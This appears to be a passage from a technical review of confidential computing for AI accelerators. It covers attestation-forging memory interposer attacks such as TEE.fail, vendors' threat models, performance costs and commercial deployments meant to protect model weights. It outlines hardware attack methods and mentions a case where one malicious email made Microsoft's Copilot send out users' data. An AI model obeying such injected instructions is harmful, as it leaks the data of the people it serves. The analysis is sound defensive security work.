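Researchers published three such attacks in 2025. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). They broke SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program, whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine. WireTap recovered a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum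 research forum. With that key, the researchers could forge reports that Intel's verification library accepted.

In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their equipment could watch only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also altered the host's operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. An attacker in a data centre would therefore need to both open the server and control its software.

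Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can tell when a value repeats. If a program writes 5 to an address, then 8, then 5 again, an observer can't read the numbers but can see that the first and third ciphertexts match. Anyone who knows that the first value was 5 then knows the third. SGX on personal computers used a stronger method that could protect only 512 MB. Intel dropped it so that servers could protect as much as a terabyte.

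Repetition of this kind probably reveals little about model weights, which are long runs of varied numbers. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because signing reuses a small set of predictable values. Chuang and colleagues recovered a machine's Provisioning Certification Key by observing Intel's attestation software produce a single signature. Intel certifies this key, and reports from both SGX and TDX depend on it. They could then sign a report that listed any software they chose as running under TDX. The machine was fully patched and had the status "UpToDate" in Intel's system.

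The researchers had a narrower result on AMD's newest server processors, where they extracted the signing key of an ordinary program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor does not protect against someone watching the memory itself.

Neither company will fix this weakness. Intel replied that the work did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption method in existing processors, so servers that use them will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

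### A borrowed GPU report

None of these attacks touches the GPU, yet TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation too. This is possible because, according to Intel's documentation, its attestation service collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU independently, checks the CPU's report itself, and forwards the GPU's report to a service run by NVIDIA. The link between the two reports is the software in the virtual machine that requests the GPU's report, and the CPU's report is the only assurance that this software can be trusted.

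A forged CPU report removes that assurance. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. They tried this on two applications built with a toolkit from the company Phala Network, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran outside any trusted execution environment.

An intruder with a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report can claim to be running the approved image on approved hardware. Unless the key broker's separate identity check catches the intruder, the broker releases the key that decrypts the model weights, and that key works on any computer. Chuang and colleagues did not steal an AI company's weights this way, and a real thief would also need a copy of the encrypted file. But the scheme was supposed to keep the weights safe even when the encrypted file was on somebody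 else's disk.

The intruder could also forge a report without entering the provider's data centre. A key extracted from one Intel machine can sign reports about any other, so the intruder could buy a server, extract its key at home and send the forged report over the network.

Checking the two reports together does not by itself solve the problem. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, defines a single token that combines the results of attesting a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token makes the combined result easier to use, but a verifier that receives a well-forged CPU report would presumably still issue it.

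Checking where the machine is helps more. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second root of trust in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, with a certificate from the cloud provider. The verifier checks that the measurements found in both the TPM's records and the CPU's report match. A server in the intruder's home has no such certificate, so it should fail the check. The prototype runs on Google's cloud. However, a server tampered with inside the provider's building would still have a valid certificate, and the developer now has to trust the provider to issue certificates properly.

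Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, a list of the individual CPUs that a user knows to be in secure places. A key extracted from any other machine would then be useless. Several blockchain projects are adopting one or both of these checks.

### Limits that no patch removes

By design, even a perfect GPU is only as safe as the virtual machine that controls it, and attackers have broken into such virtual machines without opening a server. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. One of them describes WeSee, an attack in which a malicious hypervisor sends false interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event, and can then write to the memory of an AMD confidential virtual machine. Wang and Oswald discuss this attack in their survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), as a risk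 to systems that use an H100, but they were uncertain how it would affect work on the GPU itself. CPU makers can usually fix such flaws by updating firmware or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. These updates protect a developer only if the developer refuses to release keys to machines that have not installed them.

Confidential computing does not guarantee that a protected service will keep running. This does not make model weights easier to steal, but OpenAI also wanted to protect the availability of its data centres against insiders, which requires other controls.

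Approved software can also expose data that the hardware protects. Many cloud operators manage their machines with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator with full privileges can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data. The hardware still works correctly and attestation still succeeds, because the machine is running the approved system and the administrator is using one of its ordinary features.

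Their remedy is to attest the application as well as the virtual machine. A module in the machine's operating system measures the program that needs the key, and a separate service gives the key only to that program. The module also turns off the features that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. This partly meets OpenAI's goal of keeping cloud engineers away from the weights. Schambach and colleagues also claim to defend against memory probing, but this is harder to accept because their system relies on reports from Intel TDX, and they tested it on Xeon 6 processors, a generation that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, whose software the system builds on.

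An outsider can steal data without an administrator's help by tricking the approved program. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how researchers found in 2025 that a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Attestation would not have detected the problem, since the program that sent the data was the real one. The Copilot flaw exposed users' data, but an inference server with a similar flaw could send out weights. Forough and colleagues also list as an open problem that data may leak even when the program's output is not faulty. Language models produce text piece by piece, and timing or memory activity may reveal something about the text even when the hardware hides its contents.

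Finally, the developer has to trust the chip makers. Suppose firmware with a back door carried NVIDIA's signature because of a mistake, government pressure, or a stolen signing key. Secure boot would accept the firmware, and so would an ordinary verifier, because NVIDIA also publishes the reference values. A cautious developer could keep older values and reject every update, but would then miss security fixes.

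This case is hypothetical, but outsiders can do little to rule it out while the firmware is closed. Forough and colleagues argue more generally that attestation is useful only to the extent that the recipient can understand what is being attested. If the GPU is paired with an Intel or AMD processor, the developer also depends on two companies, either of which could undo the protection.

### Data-centre technicians and the vendors' exclusion

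Under OpenAI's second measure, weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or by anyone who bribes, coerces or impersonates them. Confidential computing is designed to stop a cloud engineer who logs in to the host remotely, but Intel and AMD have decided not to defend against a technician who opens the server and attaches an interposer.

Their decision is defensible. The companies sell these processors for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control physical access to the hardware, and they disclose the limit in their technical papers. Stronger memory encryption would have reduced capacity, and a virtual machine that serves a large model needs far more than 512 MB. No chip can resist every attacker who has physical possession of it, so the makers have to choose which attacks to defend against.

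However, the main attraction of a trusted execution environment is that the developer need not trust the people who run the machine. Chuang and colleagues summarize the vendors' advice as making sure that you trust your cloud, which means the developer must still trust the cloud's technicians. The exclusion was also easier to accept when people thought the equipment cost $170,000. It costs under $1,000, which a single dishonest employee can afford.

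The stated limits are inconsistent. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model inherits the assumptions of the CPU technologies, including that an attacker with physical access to the host may read its memory, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as probing inside a chip's package. An interposer made with a soldering iron is hardly sophisticated in that sense, so a developer who read only that description could reasonably believe that the design protected against it.

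RAND said in 2024 that trusted execution environments on GPUs did not withstand physical attack, and TEE.fail has since shown that those on the CPUs beside them don't either. The vendors are honest about what they sell, but their position means that their product alone cannot meet OpenAI's requirement about technicians.

A developer could get closer to preventing such attacks by having the key broker accept only listed CPUs and protecting those machines with guards and tamper-evident seals. An intruder could then no longer use a server at home and would have to reach one of the listed machines. The guards are still needed because a technician could otherwise be alone with an approved machine. The developer would have to add the list to the broker's policy.

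## What chip makers have built since 2024 and its cost in speed

In 2024, OpenAI called for investment in the scale and speed of confidential GPUs, and NVIDIA has since made progress on scale. The first version of its technology protected one GPU at a time, the current version protects eight, and the company says its newest system protects a rack of 72.

It is less clear how much confidential computing slows a system. In published tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the system's output, and the software that runs the model often affects it more than the chip does. Most of these tests come from companies that sell confidential computing.

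### From one GPU to a rack

The original confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 allowed one GPU per virtual machine. Large models need several, so NVIDIA added a Protected PCIe mode that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode leaves the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted, so it requires one tenant to have the whole set, and a tenant who needs two GPUs must take eight. The mode also can't replace its encryption keys while it runs, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine to replace them, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

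Blackwell's circuits can encrypt NVLink traffic, but customers had to wait for software that used them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) described up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine. In August 2025, the month that paper appeared, NVIDIA's software supported only one B200 per virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA described as temporary in its release notes. A user later confirmed on NVIDIA's developer forum that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590 (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). NVIDIA has since added the B300, with one GPU or several, to the *Release Notes* for its container software.

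A B300 server can also serve several tenants at once, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential virtual machines side by side with two GPUs each, and each machine detected only its own GPUs. But the Fabric Manager, a program on the untrusted host, sets up the switches that carry the tenants' traffic. Tenants cannot yet use attestation to check which version of that program is running or what routes it has set. A tenant with several GPUs therefore still has to trust part of the host, unlike a tenant with one GPU.

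The newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA describes as "a unified security domain" covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA called it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment in a briefing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The company says the rack is in full production.

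Vera is NVIDIA's own processor, so a developer who uses the rack depends even more on NVIDIA and no longer relies on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption, which TEE.fail defeated. NVIDIA doesn't explain on the product page how Vera encrypts its memory, and the specification table has no line on encryption. Until NVIDIA publishes the method, outsiders have no basis for judging whether an interposer would work against Vera too.

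| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected domain | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight | 72, according to NVIDIA |
| Link between CPU and GPU | PCIe, encrypted by software | PCIe, encrypted by software; a faster hardware method is planned | NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link; NVIDIA counts the links as protected but gives no method |
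| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, according to NVIDIA; no method given |
| GPU memory | Firewall, no encryption | Firewall; NVIDIA documents encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000 | "Protected"; no method given |
| Availability | One GPU from 2024, eight by August 2025 | One B200 by August 2025, eight later | Rack in full production |

### The disagreement over GPU memory

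While in use, model weights are in the GPU's own memory most of the time, and sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts them there. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Verma and Drean (2026) show the memory as unencrypted in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and Yin and Wang write that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects it.

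NVIDIA's release notes describe the confidential modes of two Blackwell products, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, in nearly identical paragraphs, but only the RTX PRO 6000 paragraph adds that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted. A plausible reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the wiring, while the B200's are inside the GPU's package.

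The rest of the evidence is weaker. Asad and Grunseid's list of the boundaries that the system encrypts leaves out GPU memory, despite what their introduction suggests. Yin and Wang rely on the study by Gu and colleagues, which examined an H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. Speed tests can't show whether a chip encrypts its memory, because a dedicated circuit might do so with hardly any delay. The claim that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory is therefore too broad. The RTX PRO 6000 does, but the B200 and B300, the chips used for large models, probably rely on the firewall and the package instead. NVIDIA's word for Rubin, "protects", could mean either encryption or this kind of isolation.

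### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD makes accelerators as well as processors, and VentureBeat presents the company as an alternative to NVIDIA in its report on Rubin's encryption.

Google designs its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and each company also runs the cloud that rents them out, so the root of trust would belong to the infrastructure provider. By contrast, when an NVIDIA GPU runs in another company's cloud, NVIDIA vouches for the hardware independently of the cloud's owner.

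The performance studies below tested only NVIDIA GPUs, so their results don't indicate how much protection slows AMD's, Google's or Amazon's accelerators, or how strong any such protection is.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU.

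The slowdown is most obvious in copies between the CPU and the GPU. Normally, the GPU fetches data directly from the CPU's memory, but in confidential mode all data must pass through the encrypted bounce buffer. Yin and Wang measured a fall from 55 to 11 GB per second on the B300. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid traced the limit to the CPU, where only about one core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Running 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

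Slow copies matter most when a model starts up. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that used several pre-opened GPU sessions in parallel. They call this a 34-fold slowdown in their abstract, but both times come from confidential mode, so the ratio compares the two loaders and does not measure how much confidential mode slows loading.

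While a model is answering, the weights are already on the GPU and the copies are tiny, but one of them can still cause a delay. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and after each token the GPU sends the result back to the CPU. Without protection, the CPU requests this copy and prepares the next step without waiting for it to finish. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait, which leaves the GPU idle. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, this reduced GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%.

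Protection also slows the commands the CPU sends to the GPU. The CPU submits work in small units called kernels, and producing a single token can take hundreds of them. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, and attributed the difference to the encrypted command channel. Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown on a B300, but concluded that most of it came from the setup before encryption. If so, NVIDIA may be able to reduce it with better software.

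The third delay occurs between GPUs. When several GPUs share one model, they commonly have to combine partial results after every layer. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink encryption reduced copying speeds by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They put the loss at about 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine or exchange data, but the speeds they report fell by 16% in one case (from 185 to 156 GB per second) and 13% in another (from 149 to 130).

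Encryption may not explain all of this delay either. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, but it also added 9 to 13 between Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware adds a fixed delay.

Confidential mode also stops Blackwell's switches from adding up the GPUs' partial results, because the switches are outside the protected area and cannot read the data. Verma and Drean give this as one reason why Blackwell loses more speed than Hopper, but that is doubtful because NVIDIA listed the same multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

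### A worked example

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program to isolate the time submissions take. It imitates a 36-layer model answering eight requests at once. Each step produces one token per request. A step needs five matrix multiplications per layer and one more for the final output, for a total of 181 submissions.

They ran the program in two ways. In the first, the CPU submitted all 181 kernels separately at every step. In the second, it recorded the whole sequence once as a "CUDA graph" and then replayed it with a single command.

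| Method | Without protection | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

A protected step takes 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one when the work is submitted in separate pieces, but only 4% longer when the work is bundled into a graph. Bundling therefore removes about 98% of the added time.

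Asad and Grunseid derive from this that the added time equals the number of submissions multiplied by about 12 microseconds. But by that rule, 181 submissions would add 2,172 microseconds, only 58% of the 3,714 they measured. Each submission would have to add about 20.5 microseconds to account for all the added time.

Idle time cannot account for the whole difference. Even if the GPU did no useful work during any submission, the step would take about 5,340 microseconds, made up of 2,500 for the graph run and 15.7 for each of the 181 submissions. The measured time is 1,000 microseconds longer than that.

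The experiment is good evidence for using graphs, but the overhead can exceed 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid call that figure a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per submission when eight GPUs shared a protected domain.

They report that their rule fits vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, much more closely. Confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, roughly what the rule predicts for the 185 submissions they attribute to that step. Yin and Wang, however, ruled out submissions as the cause when they profiled vLLM on a B300. They found that 1,138 small copies, each about 44 times slower than normal, accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

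The two tests used different models, chips and loads, so each diagnosis may be right for its own system. An operator trying to recover the lost speed would have to profile the system before choosing a remedy, because graphs reduce the number of submissions but may leave such copies in place.

### What serving a model costs

Asad and Grunseid's study, published in June 2026, has the most careful comparison. They ran each test twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks, model and GPUs and changing only whether the protection was on. Confidential.ai has an interest in showing that protection slows inference only slightly, and the paper's headline result is favourable. Well-configured inference loses about 1 to 3% of its throughput (tokens produced per second), while poor configurations lose 30 to 40%.

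The low figure comes mainly from tests of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model. With 32 simultaneous requests, each with about 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. The loss was 1.5% on four GPUs instead of eight, because fewer GPUs had to exchange data. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight.

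The loss in speed also depends on the kind of work, which the operator can't always choose. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens, the loss rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt and much less for each token they generate, so a long answer spreads the initial slowdown over more tokens. A service that classifies long documents with one-word answers could therefore lose much more than 3% of its speed, even on a perfectly configured machine.

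The high figure comes from an unmodified version of SGLang, another program for serving models. It lost 34 to 39% with Qwen3-8B on one GPU because the CPU had to wait for each token to come back. NVIDIA's modification moves that wait to a separate worker thread so the main program can continue. This typically cut the loss on one GPU to below 1%, though the loss reached 6.5% for one combination of long inputs and outputs.

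The before-and-after comparison is not quite fair, because the test of the modified software used a model with 72 billion parameters instead of eight billion, and larger models lose less speed anyway. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for a model with eight billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion on the same type of GPU. However, Asad and Grunseid report that the modification cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection, so most of the improvement is probably real.

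Other studies found larger slowdowns in ordinary use. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and runs all its models this way. On B300s, they found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with software that NVIDIA had adapted. With standard vLLM, it rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% under light load. For a single user of a large model split across eight GPUs, the delay rose by 118%. Speculative decoding, a common technique that guesses several tokens ahead, then checks them together, roughly tripled the slowdown on one GPU because it requires more communication with the CPU.

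Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, another seller of confidential computing, measured speed losses of 13 to 27% for several models on a B300. Much of the loss came from a default setting in vLLM that is meant to overlap its copies with other work. This saves time on an ordinary GPU but wastes it in confidential mode, where the copies have to queue. Turning the setting off recovered 57% of the loss with one model. When requests arrived slowly enough to leave the system spare capacity, protection reduced speed by only 1.1%. The B300 results are mostly from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

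Confidential computing can also slow Hopper GPUs substantially, as it does Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21% longer with one small model and 27 to 30% longer with another. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) had already identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as the bottleneck.

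The relative slowdown can be worse on faster chips. Yin and Wang found that the same software and workload lost about 10% of their speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. Calculations took less time on the B300, but communication delays did not shrink proportionally, so the delays made up a larger share of each step. Rubin will have the same problem unless NVIDIA has also shortened those delays.

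Together, the studies suggest that a large model in confidential mode can lose as little as 1 to 3% of its speed on long answers if the serving software has been adapted. NVIDIA advertises the feature as needing no code changes, which may be true in the sense that programs still run. But the low figures depend on changes to the serving software, so someone who only turns the mode on can't assume the same result.

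### NVIDIA's 98% figure

NVIDIA promises "98% of performance" in the subtitle of *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, but "up to 98%" in the text below it. NVIDIA's table of results shows the following throughput losses for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s.

| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024 input tokens | Loss with 8,192 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
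| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98% of normal speed. The average loss is about 3.9%, so "96%" would be a fairer headline figure. "Up to 98%" slightly understates the best result, which is 99%. These are still good results, and they broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's figures for adapted software.

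The test conditions may make the slowdown from protection look slightly smaller than it is. NVIDIA used modified versions of the serving software and ran the unprotected baseline without an optional memory feature of SGLang. If that feature would have made the unprotected system faster, protection slows the system more than the table shows. NVIDIA also recorded how long users waited for the first token and introduces the table as including that measure, but the table omits it. The system reads the prompt during that wait, and Asad and Grunseid found that encryption between GPUs slows this stage the most.

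### Training

Confidential mode slows training more than serving in most of these tests, because the GPUs exchange data throughout training. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that it lengthened each training step by 11% for one of Confidential.ai's models and 13% for another, and they summarise the slowdown as 10 to 13%. That range excludes their test with FP8, a more compact number format that speeds up the arithmetic, in which steps took 24% longer.

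Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models. Training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight B300s reduced throughput by 21%. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and so takes less computation, the loss was 30%. LoRA needs less calculation at each step but almost as much coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. On eight Hopper GPUs, the losses were 18% for full training and 32% for LoRA. The range of 10 to 13% is therefore specific to one set-up, and a developer could easily lose twice as much throughput.

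All these tests used a single server. Leading models train on thousands of GPUs in many servers, and none of the studies measured how much protection slows training at that scale. The slowdown could be much larger, because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the usual fast route between servers, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card. Without it, data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU, so it crosses the slow encrypted link between GPU and CPU twice.

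As a rough illustration, suppose each GPU had to send 10 GB to another server at every training step. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large encrypted copies, each crossing of the link between CPU and GPU would take about a second, compared with 0.2 seconds at the unprotected speed. Their training steps lasted between 2.4 and 18 seconds in confidential mode, so two extra crossings could nearly double the shortest step but would add only about a tenth to the longest. Good software might hide part of the delay by doing other work at the same time. The single-server results don't show which case is closer to a real training run.

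The same obstacle affects services that read prompts on one group of servers and write answers on another, because they move large amounts of data between the two. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that arrangement, or how long it takes to start a confidential virtual machine and complete attestation.

The Vera Rubin rack could reduce the problem. It puts 72 GPUs in one domain, as many as nine of today's eight-GPU servers, so more of the traffic can stay on NVLink. NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack, but the product page gives no measurements. In training runs on thousands of GPUs, some traffic would still have to cross between racks.

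The other is a standard called TDISP, which lets a device exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell with a compatible CPU and suitable software. If network cards also supported it, servers could again use the fast route between them inside the protected area. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their system.

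## Who uses confidential accelerators, and what OpenAI has done

Apple runs part of its AI service on confidential NVIDIA GPUs, and several cloud companies rent out such GPUs or plan to. Most of the publicly known work aims to keep users' data private. A few projects aim to protect a leading developer's model weights, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the companies selling the technology. OpenAI has a team that works on confidential computing for GPUs, but its public statements don't show whether any of its models run on confidential GPUs.

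A project's progress is easy to overestimate. A vendor may announce a feature a year before anyone can buy it, and a feature on sale may have no customers using it for real work. Even real work may involve only a small model that is not worth stealing. The most important use for OpenAI's 2024 proposals is a frontier developer (a company that makes the most capable models) relying on the hardware to protect its own weights. To show this, the developer would have to describe the arrangement in enough detail for outsiders to check, or let an independent tester report on it.

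### Renting a confidential GPU

Corvex (2026), a small cloud company, announced in March that it had put confidential computing into production on B200 servers. The deployment encrypts the links between GPUs and attests both the CPU and the GPU through an Intel service. Corvex aimed the service at businesses, regulated industries and "sovereign" customers. The claim that Corvex verified the deployment comes from the company itself.

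A month later, Google had confidential virtual machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs only in preview, a trial stage before general sale, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). These machines suit companies with modest models better than they suit frontier developers, who use larger chips such as the B200 and B300.

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which it offers directly to frontier developers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The customer manages the software on a whole dedicated machine, without the provider's hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA says that AI labs "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

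This should rule out attacks by a malicious hypervisor, such as WeSee. But the provider's technicians work in the building, so a developer who rents a dedicated machine still has to worry about one of them opening it.

The launch also extended NVIDIA's support to 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. A developer who chooses one of these Rubin servers over the full Vera Rubin rack therefore relies again on the kind of memory encryption that TEE.fail defeated.

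Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is the only model developer that Sina names as a customer for the bare-metal option. Cohere plans to build the option into a service called Model Vault. Google Cloud is extending its support to machines with GB300 racks. The report also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

However, "support" can mean support that is only planned. In its own announcement that month, CoreWeave wrote that it "intends" to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, starting with selected bare-metal machines. The Rubin servers it mentioned were due in the last quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's attestation service appears to be further along. A customer can set its own key-management system to require evidence from that service before releasing a key. A developer would need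 this arrangement to protect encrypted weights.

### Weights on a customer's premises

Much of the commercial interest comes from a different problem. NVIDIA writes in the introduction to its reference architecture that frontier labs protect their models by serving them through cloud APIs, while business customers want to process sensitive data on machines they control. With confidential computing, the developer can send the model to the customer's data centre, where the customer should be unable to read the weights and the developer should be unable to read the data.

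Google announced such an arrangement for its Gemini models in April 2025. IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) described it as a way for hospitals, banks and governments to use Gemini on B200 GPUs in their own buildings, without sending data away. NVIDIA promised "dual-layer protection" for the customer's prompts and the owner's model. A year later, IT-Online reported that Gemini on Blackwell GPUs was in preview.

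SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, may have gone further. NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI and the server maker Dell use its technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary model weights on customers' premises. This is the closest of these cases to a frontier developer protecting its own weights in real use. But NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, makes the claim in one sentence on a product page, without identifying the model or explaining who controls the keys.

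These projects are also the hardest test of the technology. TEE.fail required opening a server and controlling its operating system. An infrastructure provider's dishonest technician might only be able to open the server, but a customer who owns it can do both. A bank is unlikely to solder a probe into a machine to steal Gemini, since it would risk its contract and a lawsuit. A foreign intelligence service with an agent on the bank's staff would be less deterred by those risks. Google's willingness to send Gemini to customers shows that it considers the risk commercially acceptable, which is a lower standard than being able to resist a capable state.

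### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too complex for a phone or laptop. It designed the service so that even its own staff could not read users' requests, and at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) identify the GPUs as Blackwell models and say that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for the service so that outsiders could inspect it.

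NVIDIA wrote at the time that its GPUs "are now used" in the service. Apple was more cautious, saying it would phase in all the protections during a preview over the summer.

Apple's design addresses the TEE.fail scenario in which an intruder extracts a key from a server at home and uses it to forge reports. Apple keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak users' data, it also requires software attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. The attack should fail because the intruder's server isn't in the ledger and a forged Intel report covers only one vendor's root of trust.

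An intruder who tampers with a listed server inside Google's building would be harder to stop. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. It publishes the software so researchers can look for flaws, though inspecting software cannot reveal a probe attached to a memory module. It also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, away from outside input, which makes them harder to reach through a malicious request.

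### Protecting messages and protecting weights

Apple's service is good evidence that confidential GPUs can support a consumer product. It is much weaker evidence that they can protect model weights, because weights and user data need protection from different people. In its design for containers, NVIDIA says that model owners distrust the infrastructure provider, and the people who supply the data distrust both. Apple's promise is to the people who supply data, while OpenAI's first measure was mainly for model owners.

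Some of Apple's best protections for users do little to protect model weights. One is meant to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that someone who breaks into one server then gets only the requests that happen to arrive there. But every server or group of servers that runs the model has a full copy of the weights, so a thief who wants them doesn't need to target a particular one. Apple also requires "stateless computation", which means a server keeps nothing from a request after answering it. This does little for the weights, because they have to stay in memory for as long as the server is working.

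A service can protect users' messages without protecting its model weights, or the reverse. If it loaded its weights from an unencrypted file, messages would be just as private inside the trusted execution environment, but a thief could copy the weights from the disk. A developer could also encrypt its weights so that the infrastructure provider can't read them, and still record every conversation. Confidential inference protects weights only if they are encrypted outside the trusted execution environment and release of the key depends on attestation.

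Apple and Google could have added this, but in their announcements they promise users privacy and make no specific claim about weights. NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google", so hiding the weights from Google would probably achieve little.

| Project | Latest reported stage | Main secret protected | Evidence on a frontier developer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvex's B200 service | In production (March 2026), by its own account | Customers' models and data | No frontier customer identified |
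| Google's RTX PRO 6000 machines | Preview (April 2026) | Customers' models and data | Not aimed at the largest models |
| Gemini on customers' premises | Preview (April 2026) | Customers' data and Google's model | Vendors' claim |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | In use, with protections still being added (June 2026) | Users' data | No claim about weights |
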